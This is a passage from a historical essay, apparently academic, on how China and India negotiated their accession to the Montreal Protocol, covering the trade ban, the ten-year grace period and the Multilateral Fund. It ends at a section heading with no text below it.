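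Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environmental agency, speaking before China joined the Montreal Protocol. The spokesman said that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, because one fifth of the world's people were Chinese. But he said the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would go on producing the chemicals anyway. He was defiant, but he doesn't seem to have doubted the danger.

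### China's isolation after June 1989

Zhao and Ortolano also think that China wanted to appear responsible and cooperative, partly to keep its leading voice among developing countries. This wish may have grown stronger during the negotiations, after the army opened fire on protesters in Beijing on 4 June 1989 and the main Western governments imposed sanctions. Environmental treaty talks were one of the few places where Chinese officials could still meet Western ministers and agree with them.

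The timing of China's diplomacy fits this explanation quite well. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat dates China's accession to the Vienna Convention to 11 September 1989, three months after the killings. From 1989 to October 1990, Chinese delegations attended about thirty important environmental conferences. At London in June 1990, while Indian negotiators were still holding out over technology, the Chinese delegation called its own press conference and announced that China intended to join. A 1999 Chinese history of this diplomacy, which 大塚 quotes, claims that the diplomacy helped in a distinctive way to break through the Western sanctions.

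But the advice to join came out of the Helsinki meeting, which ended on 5 May, a month before the army moved in, so the delegates' worry about world opinion was not a response to sanctions. The clearest evidence that China's foreign ministry hoped to use an environmental meeting to get the sanctions lifted concerns the Rio summit of 1992, not the ozone talks. China also kept demanding a fund after June 1989, and joined only after it had one.

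Isolation probably made the Chinese government more eager to be seen agreeing, which may explain the press conference in London better than any change of mind about CFCs. Isolation is less likely to have decided whether China joined, since refrigerator exports and the offer of aid were good reasons to join anyway.

### India's slow start and its change of approach

The trade rules surprised the Indian government in 1987. On the last day of that year, a leading newspaper attacked the government's "inaction at Montreal". The government replied that it was studying the issue, and it did not have a definite policy for more than a year.

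One reason for the delay was scientific caution. Mitra, the government's ozone adviser, pointed out that India's output of CFCs per person was only a hundredth of the treaty's ceiling for developing countries, so controls in India would have only "moral and promotional value". But K. Chaterjee, a former consultant to the environment ministry, thought senior scientists used the shortage of data as an excuse because they did not want to alarm the public or take responsibility for diverting scarce money to the problem.

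The government also consulted industry and learned how much it had to lose. The refrigerator business was growing, and CFCs had essential uses in defence, atomic energy and space research. An official could have used these facts to argue that the trade ban threatened India's power, but the objections ministers later made in public were about money, technology and fairness.

India had nothing like China's light industry ministry to press for membership. According to Pfluger, about two thirds of the Indian businesses that used the chemicals were small or informal, many of them barely profitable, and the government wasn't sure how to find them all. Its environment ministry expected a phase-out to be costly, difficult and unpopular.

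Z. A. Ansari, India's environment minister, rejected the Protocol in its existing form at London in March 1989. His delegation argued that the rich countries had caused the damage through decades of heavy use, and that it was unjust to place similar limits on everyone. A later interview with V. P. Jauhari, a deputy secretary in Ansari's ministry, suggests a deeper distrust. He reportedly said that the treaty made the South more dependent on the North, protected the polluters instead of punishing them, and helped Northern corporations make money. This comes close to a charge of domination, but his remarks survive only in paraphrase, so the strongest wording may be the interviewer's.

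Ansari did not think the environmental purpose was a pretext. Within days of the London conference he told the Indian press that the practical question was how to stop the damage, not who had caused it, "for when Doomsday comes, we are not going to be spared".

India sent no delegation to Helsinki that May. Its ambassador in Finland, K. P. Fabian, attended as an observer and sent the ministry a strongly worded letter afterwards. He warned that the developed countries would dismiss the South's concerns unless India took the lead in uniting developing countries around definite proposals. The government seems to have taken his advice, since it soon began sending senior officials with amendments to propose.

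At a meeting in Nairobi that ended in early September 1989, some developed countries objected that India, as a non-party, had no right to propose amendments. The Indian delegates took this as an attempt to silence them and break up the solidarity they were building among developing countries, and threatened to walk out. The meeting then let them speak, but told them they would have to find a party to put forward their proposals in future. Mexico did so in November.

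The developed countries' reaction to the amendments would be hard to explain if they had been trying to hold India down. The majorities that the 1987 text required for new controls could not be reached without the large consumers of CFCs, so the rich countries in effect had a veto. India wanted to abolish the veto or give developing countries one as well. By June 1990 the parties had agreed that future decisions would need separate majorities among developed and developing countries. They had also extended the export ban to all parties and removed a withdrawal clause that treated developing countries less favourably. They refused India's request to free developing countries from every limit on CFC use, but other developing countries had also refused to support it.

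The Indian government was divided. In early 1990 the press reported that an Indian company had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq. The industry and commerce ministries had approved the plant without telling India's delegates to the negotiations. When European delegates said at an informal meeting in Geneva that they were worried, the Indians answered that the contract showed how urgent it was to reach an agreement. The Europeans apparently took this for a show of strength, but the head of the Indian delegation privately urged his government to reconsider the approval.

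### Maneka Gandhi and the fear of being forced

Maneka Gandhi, the environment minister who led India's delegation to London in June 1990, made the clearest Indian complaint of pressure. *The Economic Times* reported on 17 July that she thought India could not have stayed outside the treaty indefinitely. If it had waited a few more years, she said, it might have been "forced to sign it without any concessions".

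She was describing something India had avoided by bargaining early, and she had a motive to make it sound serious because she was defending the London agreement at home. Later that month she told another newspaper that India had agreed to sign because the developed countries "agreed to all our conditions". The two remarks are consistent if India's position was getting weaker with time. Each country that joined the treaty left India with one fewer country to trade with outside it, and if India had held out to the end, it would have had nobody left to bargain alongside. Indian policy makers seem to have expected this pressure to keep growing.

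Gandhi gave a calmer account on 7 August in written answers to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. Asked whether sharp differences had arisen at the conference, she replied that India had no objection to the compromise over dates and that the conference had largely accepted its position on money and technology. The government was still considering whether to join. She did not mention the trade ban, though she had a good opportunity to tell Parliament that foreigners were coercing India. Doing so, however, would also have meant admitting that India was weak.

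India's accession took effect in September 1992, three to four months before parties had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties. That deadline may have had some influence, but the London Amendment would explain the timing equally well, since it was about to enter into force when India deposited its accession.

Arun Sukumar, writing in The Hindu in late 2013, described a different sort of pressure. India had demanded that the treaty make technology transfer compulsory. China softened its own position on this, the demand failed, and others then portrayed India as the holdout, which made it harder for the government to refuse to ratify. The article also contains the charge that India was being "arm-twisted", but this refers to a later attempt to bring hydrofluorocarbons, a group of substitutes for CFCs, under the treaty.

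Sukumar adds that the industrial countries had seen India's demand for technology as "environmental blackmail", in the words of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. So each side thought the other was coercing it. The parties could threaten India's trade, and India could threaten to make enough CFCs to undo part of the parties' progress. Gandhi's remark about being forced describes only the pressure on India, but it is still an official complaint of coercion, though a conditional one.

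### "Green imperialism"

Pfluger reports that India saw dependence on foreign substitutes as "green imperialism", which he defines as the forced imposition of environmental views for economic or political gain. If the Indian government had said this, it would have come close to alleging containment, but Pfluger quotes no official who used the phrase. His definition comes from a 2005 work, and his one quotation is from Vandana Shiva, an Indian environmental activist, in 1993, when India had already joined the Protocol. She was complaining about fairness, because she thought the developed countries were shifting the blame from manufacturers such as Du Pont to millions of poor people who used CFCs.

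Indian officials did share the fear of dependence. At a press conference in London in June 1990, Maneka Gandhi ruled out signing anything that would wipe out India's manufacturers and leave the country buying substitutes from the North. This may be the closest any Indian minister came to alleging containment, because one way to contain a country is to destroy its industry. But she was describing the treaty's effect, not what its drafters wanted. She also changed her position after the ministers compromised on technology, and announced on the last day of the conference that she would recommend the amended treaty to her government.

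Malaysia, which was already a party, used the harshest language at London. Its representative said that developing nations would not accept "environmental colonialism in whatever form it may appear". He was annoyed that the United States was still arguing over how to run the fund, and he wanted the Americans to treat the others as equal partners.

The official minutes are much milder. In its summary of the general debate, UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) does not attach countries to most of the complaints. One delegate from a developing country said that it had to turn investors away because of its CFC quota. Others worried about debt, or about a few companies making exorbitant profits from environmental protection. The complaint most relevant to trade controls came from a delegate who noticed that the developed countries were drafting laws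 to stop the transfer of technology that damaged the ozone layer, yet claimed that they could not guarantee the transfer of technology that was safe. He or she had found a real inconsistency, but was asking for more technology and did not accuse anyone of withholding it to keep poor countries weak. (A summary like this probably loses a good deal of anger, so it would be a mistake to rely on it alone.)

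### The later dispute over India's exports

By 1995 India was a party, so the ban on trade with non-parties no longer threatened it. Its new grievance was that other parties wanted to stop it from exporting CFCs to developing countries. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) attributes the proposal to Australia and lists the United States, Canada, South Africa and the European Union as supporters. The article describes the restriction in some places as a threat and in others as already agreed, but final decisions were due in Vienna that December.

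The magazine thought this was crooked, because the industrial countries could keep making CFCs, at up to 15% of their former capacity, to supply the same markets. An Indian company would have to give up its customers in other developing countries, and a European or American company could take them. India had got rid of a similar inequality in 1990.

If Indian officials had ever suspected containment, this dispute would have been a natural occasion to say so. The rule had the support of most rich countries and would have restricted a rising Indian industry. But the only diplomat the magazine quotes, an anonymous one from a developing country, thought that the negotiators in the 1980s "had forgotten" that India had four companies making and exporting CFCs. The diplomat even suggested that India's own negotiators had failed. The diplomat was therefore blaming carelessness rather than a deliberate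 effort to contain India, though a single anonymous remark can't establish what the Indian government believed.

### How much the silence counts

No Chinese official in Zhao and Ortolano's account alleges that the ban was meant to limit China's power. The Chinese documents that 大塚 quotes contain no such allegation, and Gandhi made none in her answers to Parliament or her remarks to the press. How much this silence proves depends on how likely a suspicion of containment would have been to leave a trace.

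If Indian officials had suspected that the ban was meant as containment, the suspicion would probably have left a public record. Newspapers followed the negotiations closely, ministers spoke to them freely, and officials gave interviews within months of the London conference. Accusing the West would also have been popular with the vocal minority of Indians who, according to Pfluger, watched for any sign of Northern domination. Even Sukumar, who had more than twenty years of hindsight and was arguing that India should resist a new Western proposal, accused the West only of seeking profits for its companies.

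For China the silence is weaker evidence. The archives of its foreign ministry and armed forces from these years are largely closed to historians. The available documents come mainly from environmental bodies, which were proud of what they had achieved in the ozone talks, and Zhao mostly interviewed environmental and economic officials. After June 1989 the government also had a reason to sound cooperative.

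Chinese officials were familiar with the idea that a worthy cause could hide a hostile scheme. Before the UN's 1972 Stockholm conference, they planned to use the meeting to attack American and Soviet "hegemony", and their delegation said there that no state should use environmental protection as a pretext for interfering in other countries or harming their interests. By late 1989, Chinese leaders were openly accusing the West of trying to end Communist rule by "peaceful evolution". Although the Protocol carried a real trade penalty, when Song Jian addressed his own colleagues in October 1989, he complained that rich countries were avoiding their responsibilities.

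As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that before looking at any evidence we give each government a 20% chance of having privately seen the ban as containment. Suppose also that this belief would have left a visible trace with a probability of 80% in India and 40% in China. Finding no trace then lowers the chance to about 5% for India (0.04 out of 0.84) and about 13% for China (0.12 out of 0.92). The 20% is a guess, but with any reasonable starting figure, finding no trace is considerably stronger evidence against the belief in India's case than in China's.

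The ban therefore seems never to have acquired a strategic stigma in either country, meaning a reputation among the states it targets as an instrument of containment. This claim is fairly safe for India, although some Indian officials thought the treaty served Northern domination and their minister believed that India might one day have had no choice. For China, a memo from the foreign ministry or the military could still turn up that contradicts the claim. Even then, it would be hard to explain why a government that suspected a plot to weaken it went on to report its use of CFCs to the treaty's secretariat every year and to accept foreign help in getting rid of them.

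## The ten-year grace period

Article 5 of the Protocol seems to have offered China and India ten more years to expand their CFC industries. A state that wanted to hold them back would hardly have made this offer. Any qualifying developing country could join, escape the trade ban, and keep increasing its use of CFCs through the 1990s. Whether this explains why neither government complained of containment depends on how much growth the article allowed and how much the two governments cared about it.

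### Who qualified, and for what

Under the 1987 text, which McDonald reprints, a party qualified for the grace period if it was a developing country, a term the treaty did not define, and consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person each year. A country that was over the limit when it joined could still qualify by getting below it before 1999.

An Article 5 country could then put off each limit by ten years.

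| Step in the 1987 text | Developed parties | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| CFCs down to 80% | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| CFCs down to 50% | July 1998 | July 2008 |
| Freeze on halons | January 1992 | January 2002 |
| Baseline for consumption | 1986 level | 1995–97 average, or 0.3 kg a head if that is lower |

The parties agreed in London to end CFCs by 2000, so the ten-year delay gave developing countries until 2010. Zhao and Ortolano call this deadline a key provision of the treaty.

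Despite the delay, an Article 5 country had to report its data and apply the trade ban to non-parties as soon as it joined. The dates were the same for every Article 5 country, whenever it joined, so China, a party from September 1991, had just under eight years before the freeze, and India had just under seven.

During those years a country had to keep its consumption under 0.3 kg a head, but it had no separate limit on production. Since consumption excludes exports, it could in principle produce more than that and sell the surplus to other parties. However, the article grants the delay "in order to meet its basic domestic needs", which a strict reader could say did not include building an export industry.

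The baseline rule created a perverse incentive, because the more CFCs a country used in 1995–97, the more it could use afterwards, up to the ceiling. Under the 1987 text, a country of 100 million people that averaged 10,000 tons in those years could use 5,000 tons a year from 2008. If it had expanded to 30,000 tons, it could use 15,000. The later agreement to phase out CFCs completely removed most of this incentive, though a higher baseline still meant a higher limit when the freeze began in 1999.

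The protocol also originally made it harder for developing countries to leave, which a suspicious official might have called a trap. A developed party could withdraw under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, but an Article 5 country could give notice only four years after it had taken on the postponed limits. If it used the whole delay, it could not leave before 2004. Rajan thinks the drafters wanted to stop countries from using the ten-year grace period and then leaving before the cuts. He adds that developing countries could take offence at the assumption that they would cheat. The parties dropped the rule in London, at India's request.

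### The arithmetic for India and China

India had about 850 million people in 1990. At 0.3 kg each, it could consume about 255,000 tons a year. Its factories made about 7,000 tons in 1989, which comes to 0.008 kg a head, or less than 3% of the ceiling. Running at full capacity, they would have reached 6%. To get to the ceiling by the 1999 freeze, India would have had to increase its output by over 40% every year for ten years. (Mitra's figure of 0.003 kg a head is lower still. It matches the OECD study's figure for 1986, so it may simply have been a few years old.)

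China had less room to grow, but still plenty. The OECD study gives its 1986 consumption as 46,600 tons, which was 14% of its ceiling of about 330,000 tons. By 1994 China was using 90,900 tons, about a quarter of a ceiling that had risen with its population to roughly 360,000. If its consumption had kept growing at the same rate, nearly 9% a year, China would have reached the ceiling around 2010, when it had to stop using CFCs anyway.

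The terms that China turned down in 1987 were more generous still. If its consumption had kept growing at the same rate, its average for 1995–97 would have been about 107,000 tons, and half of that is more than it used in 1986. The original treaty would therefore have let China go on using more CFCs indefinitely than it was using when the treaty was written. (The figures include halons, which the 1987 text only froze, so the real allowance would have been somewhat higher.)

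### Why the ozone layer could tolerate a delay

Rajan gives two reasons why the delay would not make ozone depletion much worse. Developing countries used only small amounts of CFCs, and millions of tons of these long-lived chemicals were already in the air.

The first reason is the better one. On the same trend, China would have consumed about 900,000 tons from 1989 to 1998. Ten years of Indian output at the 1989 level would have added 70,000 tons. McDonald reports that the companies that shared their figures with an American trade association made about 806,000 tons of the two main CFCs in 1987. That total excludes the Soviet Union and China. So a ten-year delay for the two largest developing countries would have done only slightly more damage to the ozone layer than one year of production by these companies.

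The second reason is too broad, because almost any single country, including the United States, could have used it to ask for a delay. Ten years of extra emissions do look small beside everything already in the atmosphere, but the extra tons stay there for decades.

The opposing worry was that China and India might use their whole allowance, a combined total of about 585,000 tons a year. Halving the 806,000 tons would save about 403,000, so the two countries could have cancelled that saving and added 180,000 tons more without breaking any rule. The parties were relying on them not to do this.

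That was a reasonable bet for the 1990s. By Zhao and Ortolano's account, refrigerators, foams and fire protection were among China's fastest-growing industries, and in 1997 China consumed 30% of the world's ozone-depleting substances. Its share had risen partly because the industrial countries had stopped using halons and CFCs, and its own use in 1994 was still far below what the treaty allowed. But growth of 9% a year doubles consumption about every eight years, so the delay was safe only if it ended. The drafters therefore had a reason for the unpopular withdrawal rule other than a wish to hold developing countries back.

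### Why room to grow is hard to read as containment

The treaty allowed China to increase its consumption sevenfold and India thirty-six-fold. An official who suspected containment could have checked this with a single multiplication. The grace period also did not depend on good relations with Washington.

Later events make the suspicion look even less plausible. Zhao and Ortolano report that China went from importing these chemicals to exporting them, mainly to South-East Asia, and made 34% of the world's total in 1997. China became the largest producer during the grace period. Officials deciding in 1991 could not have known this would happen, but they could see that the industrial countries were about to leave the market and that China did not have to.

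A more suspicious reading is that a delay only postpones dependence. China might spend ten years building CFC plants, then have to close them and buy substitutes from American firms that had used the time to get ahead. Developed countries could also make extra CFCs for developing ones, and Rajan points out that the South could see this allowance as a way to keep it dependent on Northern suppliers, first for CFCs and then for their replacements. The later text from the University of Oslo kept the allowance after 1996 but reduced it in steps from 2003 and ended it in 2010.

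I find this version hard to support, because Article 5 didn't require any country to wait. Chinese officials treated the delay as optional and later pushed to give up the chemicals well before the deadlines, partly because they expected an early phase-out to be cheaper.

### Why the delay was not enough

The ten-year delay was available from September 1987, but China and India both refused it. Most other eligible countries also stayed out. According to Rajan, only 26 of about 130 had joined by the end of May 1990. In Montreal, the drafters had consulted several developing countries, including Egypt, Brazil and Mexico, about the terms. But Malaysia's negotiator later said that the developing countries "had been had" because they had not understood what the treaty would cost them.

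A grace period can't by itself give a country a reason to join, because a country outside the treaty has no limits to postpone. At best, it removes almost all the burden of joining for ten years, and something else has to make joining worthwhile. For China and India, that could be the trade ban, the fund that followed, or concern for the ozone layer.

The delay still seems to have been a condition of their joining. Rajan reports that developing countries took little part in the talks on a faster timetable because they would accept any schedule that gave them ten extra years and covered their extra costs. India had earlier asked for no limit at all, subject to a review by 1999, arguing that most developing countries would not reach 0.3 kg a head within a decade anyway. If so, the ceiling would have constrained them very little, and India was probably objecting to the principle. It had some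 grounds for this, since under the treaty an industrial country could count the output of CFC plants it was already building, as long as its consumption stayed below 0.5 kg a head.

China and India's refusal to join shows that the delay was not enough to persuade them, but it may still have affected how they saw the ban. From September 1987 to June 1990, the treaty had a grace period but no fund, and their recorded complaints were about fairness, money and technology. The fund therefore can't explain why they did not allege containment in those years. The grace period could explain this, as could the lack of any strategic rivalry over CFCs.

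### South Korea, which had little room

South Korea helps distinguish between these two explanations, because a limit based on population was much less generous to a small industrial country. With about 43 million people, South Korea could consume roughly 13,000 tons a year as an Article 5 country, less than India's four factories could make.

South Korea's electronics industry made the Article 5 ceiling a tight limit. Japan had a larger industry of the same kind, and McDonald's figures put its CFC shipments in 1986 at about 133,000 tons, or 1.1 kg per person. Nearly half was for cleaning, mostly of electronic parts. The ceiling was little more than a quarter of Japan's level per person, so South Korea was probably close to it or above it.

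A small difference in consumption could greatly change a developing country's obligations. A country that used 0.29 kg per person did not face the freeze until 1999. One that used 0.31 kg was put on the developed countries' timetable and had to meet the limits already in force as soon as it joined. If its consumption had grown by 10% a year since 1986, joining in 1992 would have meant an immediate cut of over 40%.

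If the grace period is why the ban did not look like containment, South Korea had more reason than China or India to be suspicious. It was a rising exporter, and the parties were still considering a ban on goods made with CFCs. Yet the UNEP Ozone Secretariat records that it acceded to the Vienna Convention and the Protocol on 27 February 1992, almost four months before India joined. It accepted the London Amendment only that December, whereas China and India had each joined the Protocol and the amendment on the same day. This suggests that the fund mattered less to South Korea. The OECD study is consistent with this, since it put the country's costs far above what the fund would pay.

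South Korea also accepted the next set of changes, the Copenhagen Amendment, in December 1994. China had still not ratified it when Zhao and Ortolano were writing in the early 2000s, mainly because its farmers lacked a good substitute for the pesticide methyl bromide.

These dates don't show what South Korea's government thought of the trade ban, since a country may join quickly because it feels threatened. South Korea was an American ally that hosted American troops, and its government had little reason to think that Washington wanted it weak, whatever it thought of American chemical companies. The case therefore suggests that a friendly country may join without much of a grace period, but we can't infer from it how a rival would have reacted to the same terms.

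## The Multilateral Fund and the promise of technology

By March 1989 the ten-year delay had been on offer for eighteen months, and China and India were still outside the treaty. At the London conference that month they asked for money and technology. The parties promised both in June 1990, and within two years the two countries had joined. The promise may also have kept them from seeing the trade ban as containment, but this sequence of events does not establish that.

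### From a demand to a fund

The 1987 treaty already committed its parties to "facilitate" access to safe substitutes, and to arrange subsidies, aid or credit for developing countries that adopted them, according to UNEP's *The Economic Implications for Developing Countries of the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But it did not specify an amount, a payer or a date. Ansari, India's environment minister, called the provisions "delightfully vague" and asked for a global fund. According to Rajan, he also refused to accept that developing countries should have to buy the substitutes from foreign multinationals on purely commercial terms. He told the conference not to think of the fund as charity, since rich countries had already adopted the principle that the polluter pays. China went further and wanted the technology for free.

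The parties declared at Helsinki in May that they would "seek to develop" ways of funding developing countries, and set up a working group. India's ambassador reported from the meeting that most rich governments disliked the idea of a fund. They did not want a new international bureaucracy and preferred to choose their own projects through bilateral aid. He also warned his ministry that it could not argue about amounts until it had an estimate of India's costs. In June the ministry called in the companies that made and used CFCs, and together they estimated those costs at $2 billion.

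The working group met in Nairobi in August, where Mahesh Prasad, the senior official in India's environment ministry, set out India's terms. India wanted the rich countries to pay all of the incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. It also wanted the money to come on top of existing aid, an enforceable commitment to pay in the treaty itself, and the rich countries to provide the technology. They replied that they could not design a fund before anyone had worked out the costs, which was reasonable but also a convenient way to put off the decision. India accepted British help with a study of its own costs.

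In November the developing countries proposed a trust fund run by UNEP, with rich countries paying in proportion to their CFC consumption in 1986. The United States offered a programme of assistance instead, and put off deciding its size and form. In January 1990 a study for UNEP estimated the cost to developing countries at $2 billion or more, and the rich countries conceded that there should be a fund. According to Rajan, the large estimate made them more willing because developing countries plainly could not, or would not, pay this much themselves.

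By early March the two sides had agreed that the fund would cover all agreed incremental costs with additional money, and that they would share control of it. They still disagreed about who should contribute. Most developed countries wanted every state to pay according to the UN scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN budget mainly by national income. Developing countries wanted only rich countries to pay. Very little money was at stake, because the poor countries' shares would have been tiny. Rajan thinks the rich countries did not want to appear to be paying compensation, because the same principle could cost them more in later environmental treaties.

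India then tried to keep the developing countries together. In April, eighteen of them, including China, met in New Delhi and declared that they would implement the Protocol only if they got unrestricted access to the substitutes on non-commercial terms. India's environment ministry also proposed that India and China consult each other before either decided to join, and China responded positively. India's foreign ministry hoped the contacts would improve relations between the two countries, which had fought a war in 1962 and still had not settled their border.

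### The American objection

In May the United States nearly wrecked the agreement by telling the working group in Geneva that it would accept only a mechanism inside the World Bank, funded from the Bank's existing resources with no new money from donors. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department had wanted to go along with the other governments, but the White House overruled them because it worried that a fund for ozone would lead to demands for another for global warming. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating* later quoted an American in London who shared this worry and said his side did not want to find it had "put a siphon into the U.S. Treasury".

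Refusing to pay would have been a good way for the United States to keep China and India outside the treaty and cut off from its trade, if it had wanted to. But other rich countries openly opposed the American position, and at the same meeting they dropped their demand that developing countries contribute. The Indian delegation was surprised to win this point with so little debate. In the United States, Republican and Democratic politicians, the press and the companies that made CFCs all urged the administration to give way, and Margaret Thatcher appealed to President Bush personally. He withdrew the objection shortly before the London conference.

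The companies regarded the fund as a small price for the developing countries' cooperation. They may also have noticed that some of the money would come back to them, because they were developing the substitutes.

In London the Americans tried to make contributions voluntary and to give the largest donors more votes. The other delegations rejected both ideas. The United States did get a sentence in the treaty saying that the fund was "without prejudice" to later arrangements on other environmental issues.

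### What the fund paid for and who controlled it

The new Article 10, in UNEP's report of the London meeting, commits the fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs". The word "agreed" means that a country could not set the amount alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foam factory needs $500,000 of new equipment to stop using CFCs. The substitute costs an extra $100,000 a year during a two-year transition, and the better equipment saves a total of $50,000 in wasted chemicals. The incremental cost is $500,000 + $200,000 − $50,000 = $650,000. Because this is over $500,000, the fund's Executive Committee itself would have to approve the project.

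The parties attached a list of costs that the fund would cover:

- converting CFC plants, or building plants for substitutes with the same capacity as those lost
- retiring equipment early
- importing substitutes
- retraining and research
- patents, designs and extra royalties
- collecting and recycling old CFCs

Developing countries could have asked for more. UNEP had commissioned Development Alternatives, an organisation in New Delhi, to work out which costs they could legitimately claim. UNEP's draft of that study also includes extra power stations, lost export markets, help for small businesses and slower growth in the industries that used CFCs. Slower growth would have been very hard to measure, and the parties left it out of their list. But they instructed project assessors to consider how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues". A fund meant to hold India back would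 probably not have had this instruction, which addressed Maneka Gandhi's fear that the treaty would destroy India's manufacturing base.

The Executive Committee had seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, and the chair alternated between the two groups each year. If the members could not reach a consensus, a decision needed two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If three developing countries joined all seven developed ones, they would have two thirds of the votes, but the other four developing countries could still block the decision by voting against it. Developing countries likewise could not spend the donors' money without the support of most of the developed members.

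In the International Monetary Fund, by comparison, the main donors hold most of the votes. Rajan suggests that rich countries found equal control easier to accept because the money was for developing countries. When they first agreed to it, they also expected every state to contribute.

The contributing countries paid according to the UN scale, with no country paying more than 25% of the total. The United States owed $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million, the Soviet Union $6.3 million and West Germany $5.1 million. The twelve members of the European Community together owed just over a third of the total.

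### $240 million against $2 billion

The parties gave the fund $160 million for 1991–93 and allowed it to grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. According to Rajan, they were thinking particularly of India and China. The British government similarly offered $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records that the parties raised the total to $200 million when China acceded in June 1991. The extra $40 million was half of the possible increase, and it went into the common fund, not to China directly.

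| Date | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | $2 billion | India's own estimate: $1.2 billion for its plants and $800 million to run them for ten years |
| January 1990 | At least $2 billion | UNEP's tentative estimate for developing countries as a group |
| Early 1990 | $1.2 billion | The country study of India's extra costs |
| June 1990 | $160 million, or up to $240 million | The fund's budget for all developing parties, 1991–93 |

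The Indian estimate looks like an opening bid. The ministry requested about as much for India alone as the minimum that UNEP's study, a few months later, gave for the whole developing world. But even $1.2 billion was five times the fund's maximum budget of $240 million. A third of that budget would have given India $80 million, or 4% of what it first asked for.

The gap is less serious than it looks. The treaty promised to meet all agreed costs, so the budget for 1991–93 was only a first instalment. India did not have to freeze its consumption until 1999. The estimates were also too high. By November 1992 the parties' expert panels were reporting that giving up the chemicals had become much cheaper than they had thought in 1989.

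In 1999 the fund's Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million, in instalments, for closing their CFC plants. Both countries also received separate grants for the factories that used CFCs. India's $82 million was about 7% of the $1.2 billion it had wanted for its plants in 1989, though that estimate included the cost of producing substitutes. The payments were substantial, but they came years after the two governments had decided to join, and no one could have promised these amounts in 1990.

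### The dispute over patents

Governments found it harder to agree on technology transfer than on money. Rich governments generally took technology transfer to mean helping a refrigerator factory in India use a CFC substitute, while the Indian government wanted Indian companies to be able to make the substitute.

The chemical companies had little interest in that. In April 1989 a European manufacturers' group argued that making the substitutes required a lot of capital and complex processes, and recommended that developing countries learn to use them first. Each company would decide whether to license production, on normal business terms. According to the Los Angeles Times, the companies had spent millions on research and did not want to help foreign competitors build plants and undercut them.

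The developing countries replied that they were already in debt and could not keep buying products from the West forever. In London, Maneka Gandhi told the rich countries that they could sell the technology or change their laws or patent rights, but they had to start working on it.

Governments of rich countries said they could not force private companies to hand over technology, and that companies forced to do so would stop inventing. The claim that they could not do this was too strong. As the New Delhi conference had pointed out, these governments intervened in markets when they wanted to, and they were about to order the same companies to stop making CFCs. The worry about invention was more serious, because the companies were still developing some of the substitutes everyone needed.

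UNEP's economic panel had tried to accommodate both sides. Some delegations complained that only two of its 24 members came from developing countries, yet the panel recommended turning the treaty's promises into concrete commitments. It also wanted rich countries to deal with firms that might profit from blocking technology transfers, while leaving companies enough reward to develop substitutes quickly.

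The ministers settled the dispute on the last day in London. Under the new Article 10A, each party must take "every practicable step" to see that the best available substitutes and technologies reach developing countries quickly, under "fair and most favourable conditions". The treaty doesn't define "fair" or give a comparison for "most favourable". It also binds governments, but companies owned the patents.

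The fund partly made up for this weakness. It could pay for patents and royalties, so a high price was no longer a complete obstacle, but it could not make a company sell a licence. If a company refused, India could end up using the fund's money to buy the substitute from abroad, which was roughly the dependence it had feared.

Still, the companies were guarding their patents against any possible competitor, and they wanted to sell refrigerants to India and China. A government trying to weaken the two countries would have had to stop those sales too.

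### The clause that linked duties to help

The developing countries failed to get a guarantee, so they tried to make their duties conditional on technology transfer. They argued that if rich governments could cite limits on what they could deliver, poor ones should be able to do the same. The developed countries feared that such a clause would create a loophole.

Under the compromise, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial and technical help. Suppose India could not halve its CFC consumption in 2005 because the fund had not paid to convert its refrigerator factories. India would first have to take every practicable step to comply. It could then notify the treaty's secretariat that it could not comply because the help had been inadequate. The secretariat would pass the notice to the parties, and until they next met, nobody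 could begin the treaty's non-compliance procedure against India. At that meeting, the parties would decide what to do by the same double majority.

This gave India less than it wanted, because India could not excuse itself. If the developed and developing countries disagreed, it might get no relief, and the suspension would end unless the meeting extended it. The clause also covered only the limits on the chemicals, so a country could not use it to avoid applying the trade ban to non-parties.

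But the London Amendment did give developing countries some protection if the promised money and technology did not arrive. A developing country without help could keep using CFCs, so the rich countries now risked a setback if they let down those that had joined, just as the 1987 treaty had punished countries for staying outside. The parties also agreed to review by 1995 whether the money and technology had arrived, and to revise the developing countries' timetable if necessary.

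### Late payments and missing technology

The donors soon fell behind. In June 1991, nearly six months into the fund's first year, UNEP's head, Tolba, told the meeting in Nairobi that the fund had received only $12.7 million of the $53.3 million due that year. The World Bank said it had found suitable projects but could not commit to them until the money came in.

The complaints were louder in Copenhagen in November 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) describes contributions as "seriously in arrears". Some donors did not want to commit themselves beyond 1993, and one preferred to merge the ozone fund into a general environmental fund by 1995. P. Chin Fah Kui, the Malaysian minister who opened the meeting, criticised the missing payments and the attempts to change the fund's structure. Several delegations were dissatisfied with the terms for obtaining technology,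 and one still thought technology should be free.

Some donors paid late for reasons other than bad faith. One delegate, evidently from Russia, complained that his country had lost much of its territory and population but no one had recalculated its share of the budget. The Soviet Union had owed almost 12% of the budget, so its collapse alone could have left a noticeable gap. Several donors told the meeting that they had just paid.

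The chairman of the Executive Committee, a Mexican diplomat named Mateos, defended the fund's record. It had approved 60 projects that would eliminate over 30,000 tonnes of the chemicals, about a fifth of what its developing members used. The committee had taken every decision by consensus, so it had never needed the elaborate voting rule. Nine countries had plans in place, and most of them had promised to phase out the chemicals on the developed countries' timetable, without using the ten-year delay. But he warned that without more money the committee's work would stop completely, and suggested that any government that did not intend to pay should say so openly.

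His figures are good evidence that the fund was not an empty promise, but they don't really address the complaint about technology, because a project could eliminate CFCs by teaching a factory to use an imported substitute. Tolba had admitted the previous year that the technology might not be available even if the money was.

### Did the fund remove the stigma?

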